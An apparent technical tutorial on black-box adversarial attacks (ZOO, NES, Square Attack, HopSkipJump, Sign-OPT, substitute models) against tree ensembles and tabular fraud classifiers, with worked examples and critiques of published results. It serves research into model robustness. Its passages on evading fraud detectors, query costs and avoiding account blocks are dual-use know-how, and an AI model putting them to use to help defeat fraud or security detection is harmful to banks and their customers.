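An attacker therefore averages several estimates before each step. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA into an attack and used gradient-free methods to reduce the accuracy of several defended image classifiers to nearly zero. They note that an exact gradient describes an infinitesimally small region, while these methods measure the effect of a finite change.

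Natural evolution strategies (NES) draws its directions from a normal distribution instead. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use the estimate

ĝ = (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · s(x + σuᵢ)

where the uᵢ are n random vectors and σ sets how far from x the queries fall. They draw the vectors in opposite pairs, u and −u, to reduce the noise. The attack then takes a PGD step with the signs of ĝ, estimates a new gradient, and repeats. With a limit of L queries and N queries per estimate, it can take L/N steps.

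Their attack had to make an image classifier choose a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. It succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 for one commercial image classifier, so the median attack would cost about $22. One full ZOO gradient for a 299-by-299 image would cost about $1,280 at the same price.

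NES estimates the gradient of the average score over random points around x, not the gradient of the score at x. On a tree model, the score at x has a slope of zero, but the average changes gradually as x approaches a threshold, because more of the random points land on the other side.

### How wide should the step be?

The three-tree model from the previous section has thresholds at 0.5 and 0.7 for x₁ and at 0.4 for x₂. The input (0.3, 0.3) scores −2.5, and the attacker wants a positive score. A step of 0.01 in either feature crosses no threshold, so the score stays at −2.5 and the estimated slopes are zero. A step of 0.25 in x₁ raises it to 0.55 and the score to −0.5, so the forward difference is 2 / 0.25 = 8. The same step in x₂ also gives 8.

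| Estimate at (0.3, 0.3) | h or σ = 0.01 | h or σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward difference | (0, 0) | (8, 8) |
| Symmetric difference | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| SPSA, average over all directions | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| NES, long-run average | (0, 0) to 19 decimal places | (2.8, 2.9) |

The numbers in the last column differ, but their signs agree. In every case, an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 therefore moves the input to (0.55, 0.55), where the score is +1.5 and the label has changed. In the column for 0.01, extra queries would not help in practice, because a random NES point would have to land ten standard deviations away to cross even the nearest threshold.

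*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes SPSA as useful when a model is non-differentiable. On trees, SPSA is useful only if its step is wide enough. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives 10⁻⁹ as an example of a step for finite differences. In single precision, adding 10⁻⁹ to 0.3 leaves the stored value unchanged, so a program that stores features in that format would query the model twice with the same input.

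Wide steps can also help on differentiable models. The score g(x) = x + 0.05 · sin(100x) rises overall, but its slope at x = 0.35 is −3.5. A symmetric difference with h = 0.001 also gives −3.5 there. With h = 0.1 it gives about +1.2, and the estimate is positive at every x.

Rounded scores are another reason to use a wide step. If the fraud classifier reports whole percentages, raising the amount by ZOO's 0.0001 leaves the reported score at 55%, so the estimated slope is zero even though the model is a logistic regression. Raising the amount by 0.1 changes the score to 62%.

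A step can also be too wide. Suppose the score is high only when x is between 0.5 and 0.6. From x = 0.4, a forward step of 0.15 lands in this band, but a step of 0.25 goes past it, and the score doesn't change. A step wider than ε may also show a change caused by a threshold that the attacker isn't allowed to reach. An attacker who doesn't know the thresholds can try several widths up to ε.

The right step size also depends on the features' units. In RBC Borealis's tutorial, the finite-difference wrapper for XGBoost uses a step size of 5.0 in the original units of a breast-cancer dataset. This is small compared with the area of a cell nucleus, which is in the hundreds, but far larger than the whole range of its smoothness, which is less than one. Scaling the features first makes it easier to choose one step size for all of them.

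### Square Attack: keep what works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, don't estimate slopes at all. They use random search, a method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it if the result is better. Their version for images and an L∞ budget works as follows:

1. Move every pixel value up or down by the full budget ε, in a random pattern of vertical stripes.
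2. Choose the size of a square. It covers about 5% of the image at first and shrinks as the attack goes on.
3. Put the square at a random position and pick a random sign for each colour. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε, according to the sign.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range, and query the model.
5. Compute the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If this is lower than the best value so far, keep the square. Otherwise, undo it.
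6. Stop if the label has changed or the queries have run out. If not, return to step 2.

Each round uses one query. With a limit of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images for three standard image classifiers. The successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the classifier.

This works without a gradient because the attack only has to compare scores before and after each jump, as the three-tree model shows. With ε = 0.25, Square Attack considers only the four corners of the permitted box around (0.3, 0.3). Suppose it starts at (0.05, 0.05), where the score is −2.5. Changing x₁ to 0.55 raises the score to −0.5, so the attack keeps the change. Changing x₂ to 0.55 then raises the score to +1.5 and flips the label.

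Random search also does far better than random guessing when there are many features. In the earlier example, a random start put all ten features across their thresholds only once in ten billion tries. Suppose instead that every crossing improves the score, and each query moves one random feature to the top or bottom of its range. Even if all ten features start at the wrong end, the attack needs only about 59 queries on average, because it keeps each crossing it finds.

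A score-based search depends on partial progress improving the score. Take a single tree that gives +1 if x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.4, and −1 otherwise. Starting from (0.05, 0.05), changing either feature alone leaves the score at −1, so the attack undoes the change. It has to change both in the same round. Large ensembles usually have some trees that respond to one feature at a time, so changing a single feature can improve the score.

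An attack that searches only the corners can miss adversarial examples on trees, even ones it would find with a smaller budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose corners because successful L∞ attacks on networks usually end up there. Suppose a tree assigns the attacker's class only between 0.5 and 0.6, and the input is 0.4. A budget of 0.15 puts the upper corner at 0.55, inside that range, but a budget of 0.3 puts the corners at 0.1 and 0.7, both outside it. The point 0.55 is still within the larger budget, so an evaluator who tests several budgets should count a success at a small one as a success at every larger one.

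The squares were designed for image networks, whose filters process small square patches. A table's features have no spatial arrangement, so an attacker would change a random group of them instead. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels rather than squares on one image network, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

Square Attack can also find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss when a model's gradients are masked. On a digit classifier trained to resist L∞ attacks, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0% under an L2 budget of 2.5, while a single run of an L2 version of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

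### Genetic algorithms: combine what works

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered inputs. In each generation, it queries the model on every candidate and ranks them with a fitness function, which measures how close the model's scores are to the attacker's goal. It then combines features from the best candidates, makes a few random changes, and repeats.

On the three trees, one candidate might be (0.52, 0.20) and another (0.10, 0.45). Both score −0.5, because each has crossed one threshold. A child that takes x₁ from the first and x₂ from the second is (0.52, 0.45), which scores +1.5. The child is adversarial although neither parent was, and the algorithm did not have to estimate a gradient by dividing a difference in scores by a step width.

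Dyrmishi and colleagues describe fitness functions for tabular data that combine the model's score with a reward for small changes or a penalty for records that break the rules of the data. A random change can replace one merchant category with another, so the attack doesn't have to treat categories as numbers.

An evolutionary attack queries the model once per candidate per generation, so a population of 50 over 100 generations takes 5,000 queries. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compares three related algorithms on image classifiers. All three easily fooled the networks in most cases, but their success rates and query counts differed on harder tasks.

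### What the queries cost

| Attack | Queries | Result on hard trees |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 2 per feature for each estimate | Zero unless a step crosses a threshold |
| SPSA | 2 per random direction | Zero unless a step crosses a threshold |
| NES | 2 per pair of opposite directions | Zero unless a random point crosses a threshold |
| Square Attack | 1 per attempted change | Works if single changes improve the score |
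| Genetic algorithm | 1 per candidate in each generation | Works if the fitness function separates better candidates from worse |

Using fewer queries per step doesn't always reduce the total, since SPSA may need many directions to get a reliable estimate. The published totals are also hard to compare, because the NES median of 11,550 queries is for forcing a particular wrong class, while Square Attack's averages are for causing any error.

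Dyrmishi and colleagues list rate limits, slow responses and detection systems as further obstacles to an attacker who needs many queries. A fraudster may have to submit a real payment for every query, and a few hundred nearly identical payments would look suspicious. An evaluator who runs the model on their own computer can query it without submitting payments or raising suspicion.

### Three attacks on random forests and XGBoost

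Rajhans and Khawarev ran ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, against random forests and XGBoost models. Their four datasets cover phishing pages, two kinds of ordinary network traffic and encrypted traffic. They scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.3 means each feature can change by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

To summarise the results, they used a robustness index, the accuracy averaged over all budgets from zero to the maximum:

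RI = (1 / ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

The index is an approximate integral, computed from the model's accuracy at ten attack budgets between 0 and 0.3. A lower index means the attack did more damage, but the index doesn't show at which budgets accuracy fell. It is 0.5 if accuracy falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the range, and also if accuracy stays at 0.9 for half the range and then drops to 0.1 for the rest.

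| Dataset (features) | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
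| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Square Attack easily fools the XGBoost phishing detector, but an evaluator who used only ZOO would conclude that the detector was almost impossible to fool. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which changed the training data, the models and the test inputs. The average gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was 0.575 on phishing, 0.534 on UNSW-NB15, 0.541 on NF-ToN-IoT and 0.537 on HIKARI-2021. The standard deviations were at most 0.035, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

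ZOO had 20 × (48 + 1) = 980 queries per budget on the phishing data, while Square Attack had 150, which makes ZOO's result look worse. The comparison with HopSkipJump is less certain, because Rajhans and Khawarev ran it on 120 inputs instead of 300 and limited it to eight rounds with 20 samples each. An accuracy near 0.65 measured on 120 inputs has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.793 and 0.805 on the phishing forest is within sampling error. The difference between 0.362 and 0.653 on XGBoost is too large for sampling error to explain, but it could shrink if HopSkipJump had more queries.

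All the attacks could change each feature independently, so some of the altered records may describe network traffic that can't exist.

### Is the tree or the step to blame?

Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure on XGBoost is intrinsic to the model's piecewise-constant output. They tested whether more queries would help. On the phishing data, they varied the share of features ZOO measured from 12% to 100%, and the index stayed at 0.970. In a separate test, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and the index stayed at 0.920.

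These tests rule out a shortage of queries, but neither varied the width of the difference step, which the paper doesn't report. If the step is too narrow to reach a threshold, measuring more features only produces more zeros. On the three-tree model, ZOO would fail both tests in the same way with h = 0.01, but would succeed with its first gradient if h were 0.25.

Their random forests are also piecewise constant, yet ZOO did considerable damage to some of them, with an index of 0.654 on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the smoother boundaries that come from averaging trees. A simpler possibility is that the forests had more thresholds for a step to cross. On the phishing data, both models had 200 trees, but each tree in the forest could have 12 levels, with up to 4,095 thresholds, while each XGBoost tree could have only six levels, with up to 63.

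They also suggest that ZOO works better against forests when there are fewer features, citing an index of 0.949 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT. But their main results give 0.806 for UNSW-NB15. The lowest of the four forest results comes from HIKARI-2021, which has the most features, so the number of features doesn't explain the pattern.

The direction of the step may also matter. Rajhans and Khawarev describe ZOO with forward differences, which only measure how the score changes when a feature increases. At (0.55, 0.45), the three-tree model has thresholds just below the value of each feature. A forward difference with h = 0.1 crosses none of them and returns zero, while the symmetric difference that Chen and colleagues used returns 10 for each feature.

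ZOO changed the XGBoost inputs even where the predicted label stayed the same. Rajhans and Khawarev also computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, and found that these shifted under ZOO. A tree model's SHAP values change only when the input crosses a threshold, so the altered inputs must have crossed some, but ZOO mostly moved them in directions that didn't flip the label.

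Repeating the experiment with symmetric differences and several step widths up to 0.3 would show how much of the failure comes from the step. On the phishing data, estimating one gradient at each of four widths would take 4 × 96 = 384 queries, well under the 980 that ZOO had.

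## Which attacks work with the predicted label alone?

A payment page usually shows the customer "approved" or "declined" and no probability. An attacker who sees only this label can't run ZOO or Square Attack, because the label rarely changes after a small step. For example, the logistic-regression fraud classifier flags a payment of 600 euros with three-day delivery and still flags it at 590 euros. Its label is piecewise constant even though its score is smooth.

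Label-only attacks, which many papers call decision-based or hard-label attacks, use only the predicted label. They run on any type of classifier because they require only that it answers queries and that the attacker can find some input with the wrong label to start from. The starting input may be very different from the original, but the attack moves it closer to the original while checking that the label stays wrong. The attacker can stop at any time and keep the closest wrongly labeled input found so far.

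### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and describe it as the first effective label-only attack on general machine-learning models. Each round has three steps:

1. Move the current point sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original input the same.
2. Move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the new point if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the old one.

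For example, the three-tree model predicts class A when x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.4, or when x₁ is above 0.7. The original input (0.3, 0.3) is class B. Suppose the attack has reached (0.6, 0.6), at an L2 distance of 0.42 from the original. A sideways step takes it to (0.66, 0.52), and a 10% step towards the original takes it to (0.62, 0.50). The model returns class A, so the attack keeps this point, which is 0.38 from the original. Later, at (0.52, 0.45), a 10% step straight towards the original gives (0.498, 0.435). The model returns class B there, so the attack rejects the step.

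The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs, shortening them when too many steps fail. On standard image tasks, Brendel and colleagues found that it produced changes about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. Later researchers objected that this comparison used a single fixed setting for the gradient-based attack instead of tuning it for each image.

### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack uses each answer only to accept or reject one step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, combine many answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. The attack works as follows:

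1. Find a misclassified input. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes adding random noise to the original until the label changes.
2. Run a binary search on the line between this input and the original, and keep the last misclassified point, xₜ, just past the boundary.
3. Query B random points at a small distance δ from xₜ and compute the estimate v.
4. Step from xₜ in the direction of v, halving the step if the label turns correct.
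5. Return to step 2.

The estimate is

v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b

where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the probe and −1 if it doesn't. Probes that cross back over the boundary count in reverse, so v points into the misclassified region, roughly at right angles to the boundary.

On the three trees, suppose the attack starts at (0.9, 0.9). The line to (0.3, 0.3) crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0.5), and ten queries are enough to locate the crossing to within 0.001. The attack keeps (0.501, 0.501). For simplicity, take four probes at a distance of 0.05:

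- The probe to the right is class A and contributes (1, 0).
- The probe to the left is class B, so its direction (−1, 0) counts in reverse and also contributes (1, 0).
- The probes above and below are both class A, so they contribute (0, 1) and (0, −1) and cancel out.

The estimate is (0.5, 0), which points right. A step of 0.1 in that direction leads to (0.601, 0.501), which is further from the original at (0.3, 0.3). But the line from there back to the original is less steep and crosses the boundary at (0.5, 0.434), so the distance falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

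*Back in Black* reports that HopSkipJump finds smaller changes and succeeds more often than Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump also runs on trees, but Square Attack was more effective in all of Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on forests and XGBoost.

### Minimising the distance over directions

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the label into a number that an optimiser can work with. For any direction θ, they define g(θ) as the distance from the original input to the first misclassified point in that direction:

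g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 such that f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g. To measure g, the attack queries points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points. From (0.3, 0.3), the three trees give these distances:

| Direction | Distance to class A |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.400 |
| (4, 1) | 0.412 |
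| (3, 1) | 0.316 |
| (2, 1) | 0.224 |
| (1, 1) | 0.283 |
| (1, 2) | 0.447 |
| (0, 1) | never reaches it |

The model's output jumps at each threshold, but here the distance to the boundary changes gradually with the direction, because a slight turn moves the crossing point only a little way along the boundary. Direction (2, 1) is best because it leads to the corner of the class A region at (0.5, 0.4).

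The distance also jumps whenever a small change in direction makes the ray miss one part of a region and continue to the next. For example, from (0.3, 0.5), which is also in class B, a ray slightly less steep than (2, −1) enters class A at a distance of 0.224. A slightly steeper ray passes below the corner and doesn't enter class A until x₁ exceeds 0.7, at a distance of 0.447. Cheng and colleagues call the distance "usually continuous".

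To improve the direction, they add a small random vector u to it, measure the distance again, and estimate

ĝ = (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

with β = 0.005. They average 20 such estimates before each step. The method resembles the score-based estimates of SPSA and NES, except that every value of g takes a binary search of its own, so one step can cost hundreds of queries.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer queries by checking only whether a new direction is better, which takes one query. It tests the point in the new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary must be closer in the new direction. With θ = (1, 1) on the three trees, the old distance is 0.283. In direction (1.1, 1), the point at that distance is (0.509, 0.490), which is class A, so the new direction is better. The attack adds up 200 random vectors, each with a plus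 or minus sign that depends on the result of its test, and uses the sum to update θ.

They compared the attacks on a large image classifier and counted an attack as successful if its change had an L2 size below 3:

| Attack | Average change, success rate at 30,000 queries | Average change, success rate at 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 17.40, 16.6% | 4.62, 41.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues' 2018 attack | 16.77, 14.0% | 4.27, 34.0% |
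| Sign-OPT | 2.99, 50.0% | 1.21, 90.0% |

With enough queries, the label-only attack found smaller changes than a white-box attack that followed the classifier's gradient and averaged 1.51. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT needed similar numbers of queries on two smaller image datasets. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change.

### Results on boosted trees and forests

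The 2018 attack was also tested on trees, by Cheng and colleagues themselves. They trained boosted trees with LightGBM on images of handwritten digits and on HIGGS, a dataset from particle physics. The average L2 change fell as the attack made more queries:

| Dataset | About 5,000 queries | About 12,000 queries | About 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.170 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.611 | 0.558 | 0.551 |

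On a neural network for the same digits, the average change was still 1.05 after about 52,000 queries. If both experiments scaled the pixels the same way, the trees were easier to fool than the network, although they classified 98.09% of digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for the network.

The digit result barely improved after 12,000 queries. The attack may have been close to the smallest possible change, or it may have been stuck. The results don't show which, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change.

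*Decision-based Evasion Attacks on Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2020) presented a fast attack that easily fooled random forests using only the predicted label. It found that forests could be even more vulnerable than SVMs, although earlier studies had suggested that ensembles resist attacks better than single classifiers.

### How tree boundaries trap the search

An attack that starts at direction (1, 0) in the table of distances gets stuck there, because the distance is 0.400 and any slight turn makes it longer. To reach the best direction, (2, 1), the attack would first have to pass through (4, 1), where the distance is 0.412.

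All of the attacks above can get stuck at the matching boundary point, (0.7, 0.3). Boundary Attack rejects short inward steps because they land in class B. With δ = 0.05, HopSkipJump finds class A to the right and class B to the left, so it steps right, and the binary search returns it to (0.7, 0.3).

Tree boundaries have many points where a search can stop, because they consist of flat faces, each at right angles to one feature's axis. The direction estimate usually combines many features on a smooth boundary, but on a tree's flat face the label depends on a single feature, so an attacker learns nothing from nearby probes about thresholds in the others. A large ensemble has many small faces at different depths, and a search can stop at any of them.

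The convergence proofs don't rule this out. Cheng and colleagues' 2018 proof shows that the search approaches a direction where the slope of g is zero, and (1, 0) is such a direction. Their main result also assumes that the slope of g changes smoothly. On the three trees, it changes abruptly at (2, 1), where the ray hits the corner. They state a guarantee of slower convergence for functions with such kinks, but it doesn't cover jumps. The convergence proof for Sign-OPT also assumes smoothness.

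Wider probes can help. At (0.7, 0.3) with δ = 0.2, some of HopSkipJump's probes land above x₂ = 0.4 and return class A even though they are left of the boundary. This tilts the estimate upwards by about 30 degrees, so the attack can move towards the corner. But HopSkipJump shrinks δ as it approaches the original input, so later probes are less likely to reach another face.

Trying many starting directions also helps. About one direction in eight from (0.3, 0.3) gives a distance below 0.4. Sign-OPT tries 100 random directions and starts from the best, so it would almost certainly avoid this trap. With hundreds of features, 100 random directions cover far less of the space. An attacker who has the trees can read the thresholds instead. LT-Attack, which searches the trees' structure, is much faster than label-only attacks.

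### What the queries cost

The 30,000 queries for one HIGGS input would cost about $65 at the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for a commercial image classifier. But a fraudster who used HopSkipJump would have about half of the test payments declined, because the attack's probes surround a point on the boundary and a flat boundary divides them in half. A bank might block the account after a few declines.

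Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) proposes a faster search over directions, but it describes label-only attacks as among the most challenging black-box attacks, because they have to search the narrow region around the boundary where labels change.

### Records that can't exist

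HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT change every feature at once by unrelated amounts. This works for pixels but usually produces impossible records in tabular data. Suppose a payment record contains the amount, a fee of exactly 2% of the amount, the merchant's category and the age of the account. A random change to all four will almost never keep the fee at 2%. It will also give the category a fractional value and alter the account's age, which the fraudster can't control.

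Dyrmishi and colleagues group the rules into three kinds and counted how many of 53 studies of attacks on tabular data enforce each:

| Kind of rule | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Date of birth can't change | 33 |
| Types and ranges | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
| Dependent features | Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt | 28 |

Only 13 studies enforce all three. Rules about dependent features are the hardest to enforce. Researchers wrote them by hand from knowledge of the field in 14 studies and extracted them automatically from data in five. The attack can still produce impossible records if the rules are incomplete, or miss possible ones if they are too strict.

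On the three-tree model, each rule changes the smallest L2 change that turns (0.3, 0.3) into class A:

| Rule | Smallest change |
|---|---|
| None | just above 0.224 |
| x₂ must equal x₁ | just above 0.283 |
| Both values must be whole tenths | 0.361, at (0.6, 0.5) |
| x₂ is fixed | just above 0.400 |
| x₁ is fixed | impossible |

An attack that ignores the rules on which records are permitted succeeds with a budget of 0.3. If x₂ is fixed or both values must be multiples of 0.1, that success does not count, because no permitted record within the budget changes the label.

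Ignoring the rules can therefore inflate a reported success rate, especially for attacks that use generative models to produce whole records. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models break the rules. If every generated record fooled the classifier, the reported success rate would be 100%, but as few as 1% of the records would be usable.

Discarding impossible records after the attack has the opposite problem. The attack may miss valid examples that it could have found by following the rules from the start, as happened on the loan data in *FraudBench*.

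Label-only attacks must be modified to follow such rules. A binary search cannot find a midpoint between "electronics" and "grocery", and a bank's system may reject an impossible record without returning a label. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe versions of Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump for fraud data that check the type of each value and treat changes as larger if a human inspector is likely to notice them.

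### An attack for mixed tables

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed an attack for tables with both numbers and categories. It ranks the features by their SHAP values, their shares of the prediction, and works in three stages:

1. Change one feature at a time, choosing influential ones more often, and widen the search until the label changes. Numbers get a random shift and categories a valid replacement.
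2. Run a binary search between the last record with the correct label and the first with a wrong one. Categories have no midpoint, so the attack orders them by SHAP value and picks the nearest valid one.
3. Move features back towards their original values, one at a time, and undo any move that makes the label correct again.

After each change, the attack adjusts the record to satisfy the rules on ranges, whole numbers and categories.

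Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five datasets. Four were tree-based: a single decision tree, a random forest, and the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost. The others were logistic regression, two versions of the language model RoBERTa, and TabPFN, a transformer for small tables. On three of the datasets, the attack succeeded every time against every model. On the other two, which cover forest types and credit-card approvals, it succeeded against the tree-based models in 95.7% to 97.6% of cases.

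These rates are hard to compare with others because the paper gives a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 10 iterations, but no norm budget. Ten steps in the same direction would cover the whole range of a feature scaled from 0 to 1. On the forest and credit-card data, the attack used all 10 iterations on average against every tree-based model.

Some of the successes may not be adversarial examples, because any change of the predicted label counts as a success, even if the new label is correct. In Balance-Scale, one of the datasets, the label is whether a scale tips left, tips right or balances, and the features are the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. With a weight of 2 at distance 2 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 3 on the right, the scale tips left. Raising the right-hand weight to 2 makes it tip right, so a model that changes its prediction from left to right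 is correct.

It is also unclear whether the attack needs only labels. Attackers usually compute SHAP values from a model's scores, and the paper doesn't explain how to get them from labels. Estimating them from labels would take extra queries, which the reported iteration counts don't appear to include.

Results for single decision trees show how much the choice of attack matters. On the credit-card data, Kazoom and colleagues report a success rate of 95.73%, compared with 32.37% for an earlier black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha. The attacks were run on different trees, with accuracies of 76.94% and 84.97% before the attack, and the limits on the changes probably differed too. But the earlier attack was also much simpler. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, it flips binary features and adds a fixed constant to numerical ones. If the constant is 0.1 and the tree's nearest useful threshold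 is 0.2 away, this attack fails, while one that keeps widening its search can still cross the threshold.

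## Can a differentiable substitute be attacked in the victim's place?

Label-only attacks query the victim throughout the search for each adversarial example. An attacker can instead use the queries to train a differentiable copy of the victim, then run PGD on the copy as often as needed. An attacker who already has the trees can build a differentiable copy without queries by replacing each hard test with a gradual one. Either way, the attack works only if the adversarial examples also fool the original model.

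### Training a substitute on the victim's answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used a substitute to attack a remotely hosted neural network without knowing its internals or its training data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the method to other types of model. It needs only predicted labels:

1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs. They used 100 images of handwritten digits.
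2. Ask the victim to label them, and train a substitute on the answers.
3. Create a new input from each old one by taking a small step along the substitute's gradient.
4. Ask the victim to label the new inputs, and train the substitute again on the larger set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Run FGSM or PGD on the substitute and submit the results to the victim.

The new input in step 3 is

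x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

where c is the label the victim gave to x, F_c is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in the experiments. A positive λ moves the input to where the substitute is more confident of c. A negative λ moves it towards the substitute's decision boundary, where the victim's answers show whether the boundary is in the right place. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every three rounds usually made the substitute more accurate.

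The set doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. A variant that added only 400 random new inputs per round from the fourth round on reduced the ten-round total to 3,600 queries.

Suppose the attacker trains a linear substitute for the three-tree model and gets the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5, where a positive score means class A. The input (0.3, 0.3) has a score of −1.0. An FGSM step with ε = 0.21 moves it to (0.51, 0.51), where the substitute's score is +0.05. The three trees give that point a sum of +1.5, so the example transfers to them, although FGSM could not have found it by attacking them directly.

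### Why adversarial examples transfer

For linear models, FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, so any linear substitute whose weights have the same signs as the victim's produces the same step. The fraud classifier has weights of 3 for the amount and −2 for the delivery time. A substitute with weights of 10 and −1 would be a poor copy, but its FGSM step would still lower the amount and lengthen the delivery time just as the victim's would.

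A decision tree has no weights, but it learns from the same patterns in the data as a linear substitute. If large payments are more often fraudulent, the substitute gives the amount a positive weight, and the tree puts most of its fraud leaves above some threshold. An attacker can see from the substitute that lowering the amount makes a payment look less fraudulent, and a large enough reduction crosses the tree's threshold.

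Dyrmishi and colleagues say that transfer attacks on more complex models assume that the substitute and the victim have similar architectures or decision boundaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a hypothesis by Ilyas et al. that adversarial examples transfer because datasets contain patterns that help to predict the label but that small changes can destroy. Under this hypothesis, different models learn to rely on the same fragile patterns, so one change can fool several of them. This would explain transfer between very different architectures, but *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that researchers still don't fully understand the causes and that transfer doesn't always happen.

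When an attack is built on a substitute, making the victim predict a particular wrong class is much harder than causing any error. A fraud or malware detector has only two classes, so the two goals are the same.

### Which models fooled which in 2016

In an early comparison of transfer between families of models, Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks, logistic regressions, linear SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on handwritten digits.

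To measure transfer within a family, they split the training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on each set. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples against each model and tested them on the other four of the same type. To measure transfer between families, they trained one model of each type on all 50,000 training images and added an ensemble in which the five models voted.

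| Victim | Examples from the same family | Examples from across the families |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Over 94% transferred | Vulnerable |
| Neural network | At least 49% transferred | 0.82% to 38.27% transferred |
| Linear SVM | Weaker transfer | 91.43% of those made on logistic regression |
| Decision tree | Weaker transfer | 47.20% to 89.29% transferred |
| Nearest neighbours | Weaker transfer | Fairly resistant |
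| Vote of all five | – | Up to 44.14% transferred |

The decision tree has no gradient, but it was the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on other types of model. It misclassified 87.42% of those made on logistic regression. Logistic regression was also a better substitute than the neural network for attacking every victim except neural networks, so the most complex substitute isn't always the best.

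The results for attacks made on the decision tree and transferred to other models are harder to compare with the rest. Papernot and colleagues attacked the tree by moving the input to a nearby leaf with a different class, which changes only the few pixels tested on the way there. The average change in L1 norm was 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the other sources. Such a small change may fail on another model simply because that model uses other pixels.

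The decision tree's high error rate as a victim may also overstate how much the substitute contributed to the attack. FGSM changed every pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, and a change that large could send an image to a different leaf even if its direction were random. A control with random changes of the same size would have shown how much of the error came from size alone, but the paper doesn't report one.

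### Copying a tree is harder than fooling it

Papernot and colleagues also tested how well substitutes could copy each model. They compared the labels on the digit test images after nine rounds, with the sign of λ alternating:

| Victim | Labels matched by a neural network | Labels matched by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
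| Linear SVM | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.67% | 71.02% |

SVMs made poor substitutes for other types of model. An SVM agreed with another SVM on 79.80% of labels, but with the neural network and the logistic regression on only about 12%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

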